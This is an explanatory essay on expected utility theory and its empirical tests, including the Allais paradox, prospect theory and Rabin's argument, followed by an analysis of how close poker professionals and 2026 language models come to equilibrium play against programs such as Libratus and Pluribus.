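# How closely expert human decision makers approximate expected utility maximization, and what this implies for AI

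## What is expected utility maximization, and how can it be tested in people?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. For each option, the agent multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s. Economists use it both to judge how people ought to choose and to predict how they do choose. Psychologists and economists have been collecting evidence against these predictions since the 1950s, much of it from students choosing between gambles in laboratories. People who take risks for a living have more practice and more at stake,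 so their choices might fit the theory better.

Take a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and compare it with $45 for certain. The *expected value* of the flip is the average payment, ½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $50, so an agent who cares only about average money takes the flip. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and it need not rise in step with money. Suppose that for some agent the utility of a sum is its square root. Then $100 has a utility of 10, $0 has a utility of 0, and the *expected utility* of the flip is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The certain $45 has a utility of about 6.7. This agent takes the $45, and would take any certain sum above $25. In general, for an option L that yields outcome Oₖ with probability pₖ:

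EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(Oₖ)

The agent who gives up $5 of expected value here is not making a mistake. Economists call this risk aversion, and within the theory it arises only because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

Nobody can observe utilities directly, so theorists infer them from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary and only the relative distances are meaningful, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5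 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would describe the same person equally well.

### The four axioms

The holiday method presupposes that the person values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did without that presupposition. They started from bare preferences and asked what has to be true of them for a suitable utility function to exist. Write A ≼ B when the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ~ B when the agent is indifferent, and {pA, (1−p)C} for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms are:

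- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two options, so A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. However bad A is, a small enough chance of it is worth running for the sake of something better than B.
- *Independence*: if A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for every C and every p. Adding the same chance of the same outcome to two options must not reverse the preference between them.

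The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall odds. The theorem doesn't limit what the agent wants, so a miser and a philanthropist can both satisfy the axioms.

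Philosophers have disputed each axiom. Completeness looks doubtful when the options are very different, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many people insist that they would never risk their lives for $10, which would violate continuity, but the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

In a lottery the odds come with the ticket, but in a poker hand or a war they don't. Leonard Savage extended the theorem to such cases in 1954. His options are acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world: a walk without an umbrella is pleasant if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains. From preferences over acts that satisfy his axioms, Savage derived a utility function for the outcomes and also a unique set of probabilities P for the states, such that the agent prefers whichever act f has the higher value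 of

U(f) = Σ u(f(sᵢ)) · P(sᵢ)

These probabilities are subjective, and an observer infers them from the agent's bets. For example, a person who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two acts ignores every state in which both lead to the same outcome.

An agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still have inaccurate beliefs. *Coherence* means that an agent's judgments or choices are consistent with one another, as the axioms of probability or expected utility require. *Accuracy*, which psychologists also call correspondence, means that judgments match what happens in the world. Someone in Cairo who gives rain tomorrow a 90 percent chance and no rain a 10 percent chance is coherent, but badly inaccurate on nearly every day of the year.

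The usual defence of coherence is that incoherent agents expose themselves to guaranteed losses. Suppose a man puts the chance of rain at 60 percent and the chance of no rain at 60 percent too. He should therefore consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities but together guaranteeing a loss, is called a *Dutch book*. The equivalent for preferences is a *money pump*. Suppose a woman finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C, which violates transitivity. Starting with A, she swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a dollar to swap C for A, so she has spent a dollar to end up with what she already had. Whether people in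 real markets lose much this way is a separate empirical question.

### The Allais choices

Independence is the axiom that experimenters have attacked most. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices in which people seem to break it. He used prizes of 100 and 500 million francs, which later experimenters turned into $1 million and $5 million. Picture an urn with 100 tickets:

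| Option | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. They commonly choose A, a certain $1 million, and then prefer D, a 10 percent chance of $5 million, to C, an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

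No utility function fits that pair. With prizes in millions, preferring A to B means

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the values of u(0), u(1) and u(5), so no degree of risk aversion can explain the pattern. The two options in each choice have the same last column in the table, so under independence that column should not affect the choice. Without it, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

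Allais thought that people could reasonably choose A and D. *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) re-examines the 1952 Paris conference where Allais clashed with Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson, and concludes that Allais offered the example as an argument about "the rational man", not about real people. On that view, a very prudent person may reasonably value the certainty of A for its own sake. An expert who violates independence therefore departs from expected utility, but showing that the expert has made a mistake requires a further argument.

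How often people choose A and D depends heavily on how the experimenter poses the problem. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko pooled 83 experiments from 30 articles, with 9,152 observations. In a famous version from 1979, 59 percent of 75 subjects chose A and D, and nobody chose the opposite violating pair, B and C. In a laboratory experiment with small payoffs, only 4 of 79 subjects playing for imaginary money and 6 of 74 playing for real money violated the axiom in either direction. The paradox is most common when the prizes are huge and imaginary, and also when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the riskier option divides the shifted probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes, whereas Allais split it ten to one in favor of the best. Blavatskyy and colleagues call the finding fragile, which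 matters when interpreting how professionals, including traders, answer problems of this type.

### Prospect theory

The main rival to expected utility as a description of behaviour is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It changes the formula in three places. People value outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, usually the status quo, and not as final wealth (*reference dependence*). They give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size (*loss aversion*). And they do not weigh outcomes by the probabilities themselves but by a function w of them, which typically exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. For a gamble that yields a gain x with probability p and a loss y otherwise, the value is

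w⁺(p) · u(x) + w⁻(1−p) · λ · u(y)

where u(y) is negative, w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ, usually above 1, is the strength of loss aversion.

Probability weighting explains the Allais pattern. People give the 1 percent chance of nothing in option B a weight well above 0.01, which makes B less attractive than a certain million. In the second choice, they give 10 and 11 percent nearly the same weight, so they choose the larger prize.

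In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) tested probability weighting against the newer salience theory, in which people overweight the states of the world where the options' payoffs differ most. They gave subjects Allais-type choices twice, once with the two lotteries' payoffs independent and once with both tied to the same random draw. Tying the payoffs would make no difference if probability weighting alone caused the Allais paradox, but would eliminate the paradox if salience alone caused it. The paradox still occurred with tied payoffs, but it was more than twice as common with independent ones. The statistical model that fitted the data best classed 38 percent of subjects as prospect theory types, 34 percent as salience types and 28 percent as expected utility maximizers. Prospect theory therefore describes most individuals poorly, even though its group is the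 largest.

### Why reactions to small wins and losses count as evidence

If utility depends on total wealth, an expected utility maximizer should be almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that a maximizer who is noticeably averse to small risks across a wide range of wealth levels would have to be implausibly averse to large ones.

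Suppose that at any level of wealth W a person turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11. Then the eleven dollars above W are together worth no more to her than the ten dollars below it, and on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. Since extra dollars never become more valuable as wealth grows, the dollar at W + 11 is worth at most 10/11 of the dollar at W − 10. She would refuse the same bet if she were $21 richer, so the next step multiplies the value by 10/11 again. After 42 steps, less than $900 further up, a dollar is worth under 2 percent of what it was at the start. Nobody's money loses its value that fast. Rabin's theorem turns this reasoning into bounds that hold for every utility function with diminishing marginal utility:

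| If she always refuses this 50-50 bet | she also refuses this one |
| --- | --- |
| lose $100 / gain $101 | lose $10,000 / gain any sum |
| lose $100 / gain $110 | lose $1,000 / gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 / gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 / gain any sum |
| lose $10,000 / gain $11,000 | lose $100,000 / gain any sum |

It is ordinary to refuse the bets on the left but absurd to refuse those on the right. Absurd refusals follow even if the person doesn't refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone who refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105 only while her lifetime wealth is under $350,000 must, at $340,000, refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

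If people maximize the expected utility of their total wealth, wins and losses that are small relative to that wealth should barely change their willingness to take risks. Suppose a person has $100,000 and their utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common textbook choice. They will accept an even chance of losing $100 if the possible gain exceeds $100.10. If they first lose $1,000, the gain they require rises by about a tenth of a cent. So a card player with a comfortable bankroll who becomes visibly bolder or more timid after losing one modest pot is not maximizing the expected utility of total wealth under any plausible utility function, unless the player learned something from the loss, such as how good the opponents are.

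Rabin's explanation was loss aversion, which Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) tested in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*. They measured the probability that each subject weighted as one half, then offered the bet again at that probability to remove the effect of probability weighting. They found no role for weighting or for the curvature of utility, and attributed the paradox entirely to reference dependence and loss aversion. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports Cox and Sadiraj's objection to Rabin that the absurdities follow only if utility depends on wealth, and disappear if it depends on income. The objection is logically correct, but a utility of income counts gains and losses from a person's current position, and Bleichrodt and colleagues class it as a form of reference dependence. On either view, behaviour that shifts with small recent results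 must depend on something other than total wealth.

### Scoring consistency: 168 students and 50 budgets

Allais problems show whether someone's choices violate expected utility, but not by how much. To measure how closely choices fit a utility function, economists observe how a person spends money as prices change and calculate the *consistency index* (CCEI, for critical cost-efficiency index), a score from 0 to 1. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a day on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and he buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices swap, and he buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can fit both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other. The contradiction disappears if each day's budget is cut by a fifth, to $8, because the rejected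 basket would then have left no money over, so his score is 0.80.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, used this index to test all the axioms at once. Their subjects were 168 undergraduates at two Californian universities. Each faced 50 budgets and on each divided it among three securities with different prices, knowing that exactly one security would pay off and that all three were equally likely to. At the end the computer picked one round at random and paid it out. From the 50 choices the researchers computed three scores for each student, each stricter than the one before:

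- The basic score measures fit with any increasing utility function at all.
- The second score adds monotonicity: never pick an option when another on offer gives a plainly better spread of payoffs. Here that rules out buying more of a dearer security than of a cheaper one, since both are equally likely to pay.
- The third score adds independence, and so measures fit with expected utility itself.

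The median scores on the three tests were 0.968, 0.898 and 0.874. Twenty-seven students (16 percent) were perfectly consistent on the basic test, and none were on the other two. With a lower pass mark of 0.95, 63 percent passed the first test, 28 percent the second and 16 percent the third.

Most of these students' shortfall from expected utility therefore came from ordering (completeness and transitivity) and monotonicity, rather than independence. The shortfall from ordering and monotonicity was larger than the extra shortfall from independence for 85 percent of the students, and more than twice as large for 74 percent. For 65 students, independence added no shortfall. This is also a problem for prospect theory, because its modern form keeps ordering and monotonicity. Theories that give up only transitivity do no better, because all 141 students with any inconsistency had contradicted themselves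 directly between some pair of choices, as the shopper did, rather than only through a longer cycle of choices.

The experiment never offered a 1 percent chance, so it omitted the combinations of small chances and near-certainties with which the Allais choices test expected utility most severely. Still, the result agrees with the pooled Allais data, in which violations are less common when stakes are modest. The non-expert baseline is a person whose choices roughly fit some utility function, with many plain errors and a smaller systematic departure from independence.

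### What such tests can and cannot pick up

A theorist can remove any violation by describing the outcomes finely enough. If the "nothing" in option B becomes "nothing, plus the regret of having thrown away a certain million", it is a different outcome from the "nothing" in D. The last step of the algebra then fails, and choosing A and D is consistent with expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. One is to restrict what may count as part of an outcome. The other is to accept that the theory is a way of organizing preferences and not a standard that anyone could fail. The theory can be tested only under the first response, so researchers who study experts define the outcomes in advance, usually as money or points. A violation then shows that no utility function over those outcomes fits the choices, which is weaker than showing that no utility function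 fits at all.

Noise is a more practical problem. Two of the four possible ways to answer the two Allais questions violate expected utility, so a subject who flips coins violates it half the time. In one large study in the collection of Blavatskyy and colleagues, 50 percent of the 236 subjects violated it. The evidence of a systematic pattern is the imbalance between the two violations, with 44 percent of subjects making the one Allais predicted and 7 percent making the other.

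Random choices can also score well. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who obeyed monotonicity and otherwise chose at random. With two securities, the simpler design used in most earlier experiments, more than 80 percent of these simulated subjects scored above 0.9 for expected utility, compared with about 20 percent with three securities. A high score therefore means little unless we know how random choices would score on the same test. In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) shows that of two people, the one with less stable preferences can get the higher score. He also doubts the common interpretation of the shortfall as wasted income. The index is best treated as a rough measure, more reliable for large differences than for small ones.

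The theorem concerns the pattern of choices, so a person can satisfy it without calculating anything. One of the Californian students spent about the same amount on each of the three securities, round after round. Maximizing the expected logarithm of the payoff requires exactly this, but so does the rule "split the money three ways", and no record of choices could distinguish the two. The difference doesn't matter to economists who only want to predict behaviour. It matters more for experts, because a rule that matches maximization in familiar conditions may stop doing so when the conditions change.

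### Within a task and overall

A student who scored perfectly in that laboratory would have shown one consistent utility function for tokens over one hour. *Maximizing within a task* means choosing well by one given measure, such as chips won, in a bounded activity. *Maximizing overall*, which the axioms require when applied to a whole life, means that all of a person's choices, across activities and times, fit a single utility function.

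People seem to find the second much harder. Samuelson discussed a colleague who would turn down a single 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200. He proved that an expected utility maximizer who refuses this bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse a package of a hundred such bets. Yet the package has an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money, and Rabin remarks that virtually everybody would find it attractive. Besides loss aversion, Rabin attributes the inconsistency to people judging risks one at a time. They may refuse the bet every day for a hundred days but accept all hundred bets if offered them together.

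Experts can also treat risk differently from one setting to another. A poker professional might ignore the swings of a $2,000 pot and play to maximize expected winnings, then the next morning pay far more than the expected loss to insure a $600 phone. The poker could be flawless as measured by chips won, but no single utility function for money would fit both choices.

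## How close do poker professionals come to the best available play?

Poker is a good test of maximizing within a task because players keep score in chips and make thousands of similar decisions, and computers can now approximate a strategy for the two-player game that nobody can beat on average. Rabin's argument implies that an expected utility maximizer should be nearly risk-neutral when the stakes are small relative to their wealth, so expected chips are then a fair stand-in for expected utility. The best evidence on top professionals by this standard comes from 2017, when four specialists lost to a computer program at about three times the rate at which a strong professional normally wins.

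Most of the studies use Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. "Heads-up" means only two people play, and "no-limit" means a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips.

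### The arithmetic of calling and bluffing

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and, after the last card, the opponent bets 50. A call costs 50 and wins 150 if the caller has the better hand. If the chance of that is p, the average result of calling is

p × 150 − (1 − p) × 50 = 200p − 50

which is positive when p is above 25 percent. Folding is worth zero, because the chips already in the pot no longer belong to either player. Players call this comparison of price and prize *pot odds*, and any professional can do it in a moment. Estimating p is much harder, since it depends on how often the opponent bets with a weak hand.

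In the simplest case, the bettor has either a hand that beats the defender's or a bluff that loses to it, so p is the share of bets that are bluffs. The defender gains by always calling if that share is above 25 percent and by always folding if it is below. The bettor can prevent both by making exactly one bet in four a bluff.

The defender's calling rate follows from the bluffer's side of the same bet. A bluff wins the 100 in the pot when the defender folds and loses 50 when the defender calls. If the defender calls with frequency c, the bluff is worth

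(1 − c) × 100 − c × 50 = 100 − 150c

on average, which is zero when c is two thirds. A defender who calls less often than that invites the bettor to bluff with every weak hand, and one who calls more often makes every bluff a loser. The size of the bet matters: for a bet of 100 into the same pot, the figures become one bluff in three bets and one call in two.

When one bet in four is a bluff and the defender calls two times in three, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each is then playing an *equilibrium strategy*. In a two-player game where one player's winnings are the other's losses, such a strategy cannot be beaten on average, as long as the players take turns in the better seat.

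### Equilibrium play and the best reply

Maximizing expected value means choosing the best reply to what one believes about a particular opponent, which can differ from equilibrium play. A defender who thinks that 40 percent of the bets are bluffs expects to gain 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 50 = 30 chips from each call and should always call, while one who thinks that only 10 percent are bluffs expects to lose 30 and should always fold. Calling two times in three, the equilibrium rate, is a best reply only if the defender thinks that exactly 25 percent are bluffs, and then any other calling rate is just as good, because calling and folding are both worth zero. So a professional who departs from equilibrium has made a mistake only if their beliefs about the opponent don't justify the departure, and researchers seldom know those beliefs.

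Departing from equilibrium is risky because the opponent may notice. Igor Kurganov, a former professional, explains in Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* that a player who adjusts to an opponent's mistake becomes exploitable in turn. He adjusts less against people he thinks are as good as he is. Some teachers advise starting a tournament close to equilibrium and departing from it only after watching the other players. An expected utility maximizer who began with vague beliefs about strangers and then learned about them would do roughly the same.

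Adapting to weak opponents can bring large gains. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (*AlphaExploitem*, 2026) trained a program that uses the record of earlier hands, and tested it in two miniature poker games against opponents with built-in flaws. In the larger game it won about 1.0 big blind (the bigger of the two forced bets that start each hand) per hand, compared with about 0.5 for a similar program trained only against versions of itself. In the smaller game the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. However, the flawed opponents never changed their play, and human opponents who kept losing presumably would.

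*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error, which helps in reading the evidence on professionals. An *expected value mistake* is an action that an equilibrium strategy never takes in that situation and that loses chips even against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is taking an action that the equilibrium strategy also takes, but too often or too rarely. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors makes only frequency mistakes. They break even on average against an opponent who picks at random, but an opponent who notices the pattern can beat them every time.

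### Experienced players and novices in a four-card game

Full hold'em is too large for anyone to compute the exact equilibrium, so Van Essen and Wooders (2013), in *Blind Stealing*, built a game small enough to solve by hand. They recruited 34 students who had played online poker, for more than four years on average, and 42 who had not. None was described as a professional. Earlier work had failed to find equilibrium play among poker professionals in an abstract game, so the new game kept poker's vocabulary to give skills from real play the best chance of carrying over.

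The deck has one ace and three kings, and each player gets one card. One player, the small blind, puts in one chip, and the other, the big blind, puts in two. The small blind then either folds or bets three more chips. If the small blind bets, the big blind either folds or calls with two more. After a call, an ace wins the eight-chip pot, and two kings split it.

Anyone with an ace should obviously play it, so the interest lies in the kings. A small blind who bluffs with a king runs into the ace a third of the time and loses three chips. Otherwise the opponent also has a king, and the bluffer ends up one chip ahead after a call and three ahead after a fold. If the opponent calls with a king at rate c, the bluff is worth

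⅓ × (−3) + ⅔ × [c × 1 + (1 − c) × 3] = 1 − 4c/3

and this is zero when c is 75 percent. The big blind, for their part, loses two chips by calling against an ace and gains two by calling against a king, so they are indifferent when half of the bets they face come from aces. That happens when the small blind bluffs with 50 percent of kings.

Each pair played up to 200 hands, swapping seats after every hand, with 200 chips between them. At the end, one of the two won $50, and a player holding k chips had a k/200 chance of winning it. Because the only possible outcomes were $50 or nothing, maximizing expected utility meant maximizing expected chips, whatever a player's attitude to risk. A curved utility function therefore can't explain a choice that looks cautious.

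| | Bluffed with a king | Called with a king |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |
| Experienced players, hands 1–100 | 65.5% | 73.3% |
| Novices, hands 1–100 | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| Experienced players, hands 101–200 | 65.7% | 75.3% |
| Novices, hands 101–200 | 65.3% | 77.0% |

In the first half, the experienced players bluffed too often, but by about a third less than the novices, and they called at close to the equilibrium rate. A hundred hands later, the novices had caught up on average, though they still differed more from one another than the experienced players did.

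The averages make both groups look closer to equilibrium than many of their members were. In the last hundred hands, 19 of the 34 experienced players and 30 of the 42 novices bluffed at rates statistically incompatible with the equilibrium. For calling, the counts were 15 and 24. If everyone had been playing the equilibrium, chance would have produced about two such cases in each group.

Over the whole match the experienced players called with 74.3 percent of their kings, and at that rate a bluff was worth 0.01 chips by the formula above. Their excess bluffs, the most visible departure from equilibrium, therefore cost them practically nothing. They lost more through their calling, even though it looks perfect in the table. Since opponents bluffed with about 66 percent of their kings, a player who called with a king faced another king 57 percent of the time, and each call earned an average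 of 0.27 chips. A maximizer who knew this would have called every time. By folding about a quarter of their kings, players gave up around four chips each over a full match, or one dollar in expected winnings. One experienced player did call every time, and Van Essen and Wooders point out that this was the best reply because that player's opponent bluffed too often.

Sixteen of the experienced players also provided records of their online games. Players who put money into ten percentage points more of the pots online tended to bluff about ten points more often in the laboratory. The equilibrium of the four-card game is the same for everyone, so personal style should not affect how often a player bluffs. The players seem to have brought habits that had worked elsewhere, as well as some skill in finding the right frequencies.

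### What three machines won from professionals

The best measure of how many chips professionals lose through imperfect play in the full game is their record against strong computer programs. Researchers score these matches in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a professional playing heads-up should aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

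| Program | Hands | Human opponents | Program's average win (mbb per hand) | Statistical uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 44,852 | 33 professionals, not heads-up specialists | 486 | more than 20 standard errors from zero |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | 4 leading heads-up specialists | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, 2019, one copy against five humans | 10,000 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 48 | standard error 25, p = 0.028 |
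| Pluribus, 2019, five copies against one human | 10,000 | 2 professionals, one at a time | 32 | standard error 15, p = 0.014 |

DeepStack's margin is the largest but is the weakest evidence about top players. Its opponents lost 486 mbb per hand, about two thirds of what they would have lost by folding every hand, and a competent heads-up player should not lose that much. The players had described themselves as professionals when they registered, and only the top three finishers won prize money. Only 11 played the 3,000 hands asked of them. DeepStack beat those 11 by an average of 394 mbb per hand, and its margin was statistically significant against ten of them. The best of the 11 lost 70 mbb per hand, which could have been due to bad luck.

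The Libratus match had better opponents and better incentives. Brown and Sandholm (2017) recruited four of the top specialists in the heads-up game, who played for 20 days. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the four divided another $120,000 according to how far each outperformed the worst of the group. Libratus beat all four, winning an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, or $14.70 with a $100 big blind. The reported p-value, which assumes that the hands were independent, implies a standard error of about 40 mbb, so the true margin could plausibly have been anywhere from 70 to 225 mbb per hand.

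An equilibrium player would have lost nothing to Libratus on average, whereas the four specialists lost roughly 147 mbb per hand. This figure probably understates how far they were from equilibrium. Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' weaknesses, because doing so would have made it exploitable too. Instead, it spent the nights computing better responses to the bet sizes the humans had favoured during the day. It therefore profited from expected value mistakes but mostly not from frequency mistakes, and an opponent who had studied the four players' habits might have won more. On the other hand, some of the loss may have come from probing the machine for weaknesses. An average over 120,000 hands also can't show whether the errors clustered after big wins or losses.

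Pluribus played the more popular six-player game, against professionals who had each won more than $1 million. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* calls its win rate of 48 mbb per hand very high against such players, but the evidence is weaker than for Libratus. A 95 percent interval around 48 just includes zero, and the paper's p-value comes from a one-sided test. The five humans at the table shared the loss, so each lost an average of about 10 mbb per hand. A player who folds every hand at a six-player table loses about 250 mbb per hand. On this rough scale, the six-player professionals lost about 4 percent of what they would have lost by always folding, compared with 20 percent for the heads-up specialists who faced Libratus.

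Pluribus beat these professionals, but its win doesn't show how far either side was from the best available play. Pluribus can't provide a firm standard of perfect play because, with three or more players, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average if the others follow a different equilibrium or none at all. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many equilibria, so players who each pick one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced.

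### Solvers, and what a player can memorize

The three matches are probably better evidence about the professionals of a decade ago than about today's. Software that approximates equilibrium play, called a *solver*, has since become affordable for anyone who plays for a living. According to Scientific American, elite players now consider studying with solvers essential. Liv Boeree, a former professional and World Series of Poker champion, says that a player who tried high stakes without them would "get eaten alive", and that most of those who rejected solvers fell behind.

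Solvers and programs like Pluribus also corrected some beliefs that professionals shared. Professionals used to regard it as a beginner's error to call a bet in one round and then open the betting in the next, known as donk betting. Pluribus, which learned only by playing against itself, does this far more often than they do. Its play also confirmed the conventional wisdom that most players should not enter a pot by merely calling the big blind. Professionals were apparently wrong about donk betting despite having played huge numbers of hands for real money, which is possible because poker feedback is so noisy. In 2015 a team of professionals beat a computer program by 91 mbb per hand, and Moravčík and colleagues cite that match as a sign that even 80,000 hands may be too few to separate players of clearly different skill with statistical confidence.

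Players can memorize only part of the best available play. Before the shared cards appear, there are 169 types of starting hand and a limited number of betting sequences. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) covers all of these decisions for one common heads-up format with 12 tables, which give the frequency of each action for each hand, and reports that human players spend months memorizing such tables. But the first three shared cards can form 22,100 different sets, and the whole heads-up game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Professionals memorize the solver's output for simple and common situations and try to draw general lessons from the rest.

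Li and colleagues' guidance for the later rounds, written by the expert players among them, shows roughly what such lessons look like. It sorts situations into about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand, with rules such as betting with strong hands and bluffs and checking (declining to bet) with middling hands. The researchers report that these rules aren't a strong strategy by themselves. The player still has to judge which of several rules applies to a particular hand.

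Direct comparisons of recent human play with solver output are scarce. *Human Behavior vs Game Theory Optimal*, an undergraduate thesis by Hirose (2025), compares play in more than 8,000 online hands, which Hirose played and recorded himself, with a solver's frequencies for the same shared cards. The players generally bet more often than the solver, although their betting rose and fell in the same situations. On the second-to-last betting round, the excess shrank as the pot grew. The excess betting matches the excess bluffing in the four-card game, but the sample comes from one person's tables, and nothing in the abstract suggests that the players were professionals. Betting more often than the solver may also have been correct if opponents folded too often.

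### Language models at the table in 2026

General-purpose language models learn about poker from books, forums and published solver analysis, much as a studious human does. Until recently they played badly. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) tested models that were already old by then, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. In two simplified forms of poker, every model lost to programs that aim for equilibrium play. The models relied on rules of thumb, misjudged the strength of their hands, and sometimes explained why folding was right and then raised. However, each pairing lasted only 100 hands, which is very few for poker.

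A month later Provost and colleagues, who work for the solver company GTO Wizard, published a larger test of newer models. Each model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against the company's own program, with a scoring method that removes much of the luck. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 1,362, about twice as much as a program that always folded. In May, Li and colleagues reported that the newer GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb per hand on its own and 57 when it could consult their written guidance. The guidance cut Claude Opus 4.6's losses from 204 to 80. The models received no poker training for these tests and had no access to a solver during play.

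These losses are in the same range as the 147 mbb that the four specialists lost to Libratus. The comparison is loose because the programs were different and GTO Wizard's may well be stronger. Provost and colleagues tested no human players and judged that the models were still progressing toward professional level, citing a typical win rate of about 50 mbb per hand for strong professionals. That win rate comes from games against other people, so it doesn't show how a professional would do against GTO Wizard's program. At most, these results support the conclusion that by May 2026 the best models, when given expert notes, lost less per hand to a near-perfect opponent than top specialists had in 2017. The pace of improvement suggests that newer models do even better.

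The benchmark also overstates the models' skill in one respect, because GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponent. The models lose chips for expected value mistakes but not for frequency mistakes, and they appear to make many frequency mistakes. They seem to choose the most profitable action for the cards they hold without accounting for what they would do with other cards in the same spot. GPT-5.3, for instance, re-raised an opening bet only with its best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant professional would soon learn to fold to its re-raises.

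## Do wins and losses change how skilled poker players take risks?

Hand-by-hand and match-by-match records of online poker, unlike overall win rates, can show how players respond to recent results. These records suggest that experienced players often take more risk when losing, and that the better ones tend to quit once ahead. In the most detailed data, though, most individual players show no detectable pattern.

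### What a maximizer would do after a big pot

Rabin's argument implies that winning or losing one modest pot should barely change an expected utility maximizer's attitude to risk. A maximizer may still have legitimate reasons to play differently after a loss. The player may have learned from the hand that an opponent bluffs more than they thought. Opponents who have just seen a bluff fail may call more often, in which case the player should bluff less. A player who sizes bets to their bankroll may also move to a lower-stakes table after a bad run, though that is a change toward caution.

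Quitting works the same way. For a player with an edge, another hour at the table is worth as much after a loss as after a win. They should leave when they are tired, when the opponents are too good or when they have something better to do. The evening's results matter only as evidence about one of those things.

Researchers have described two ways people depart from this. The *break-even effect*, or chasing losses, is a tendency to take more risk when behind in the hope of getting back to even. The *house money effect* is a tendency to take more risk when ahead, as if the winnings still belonged to the casino.

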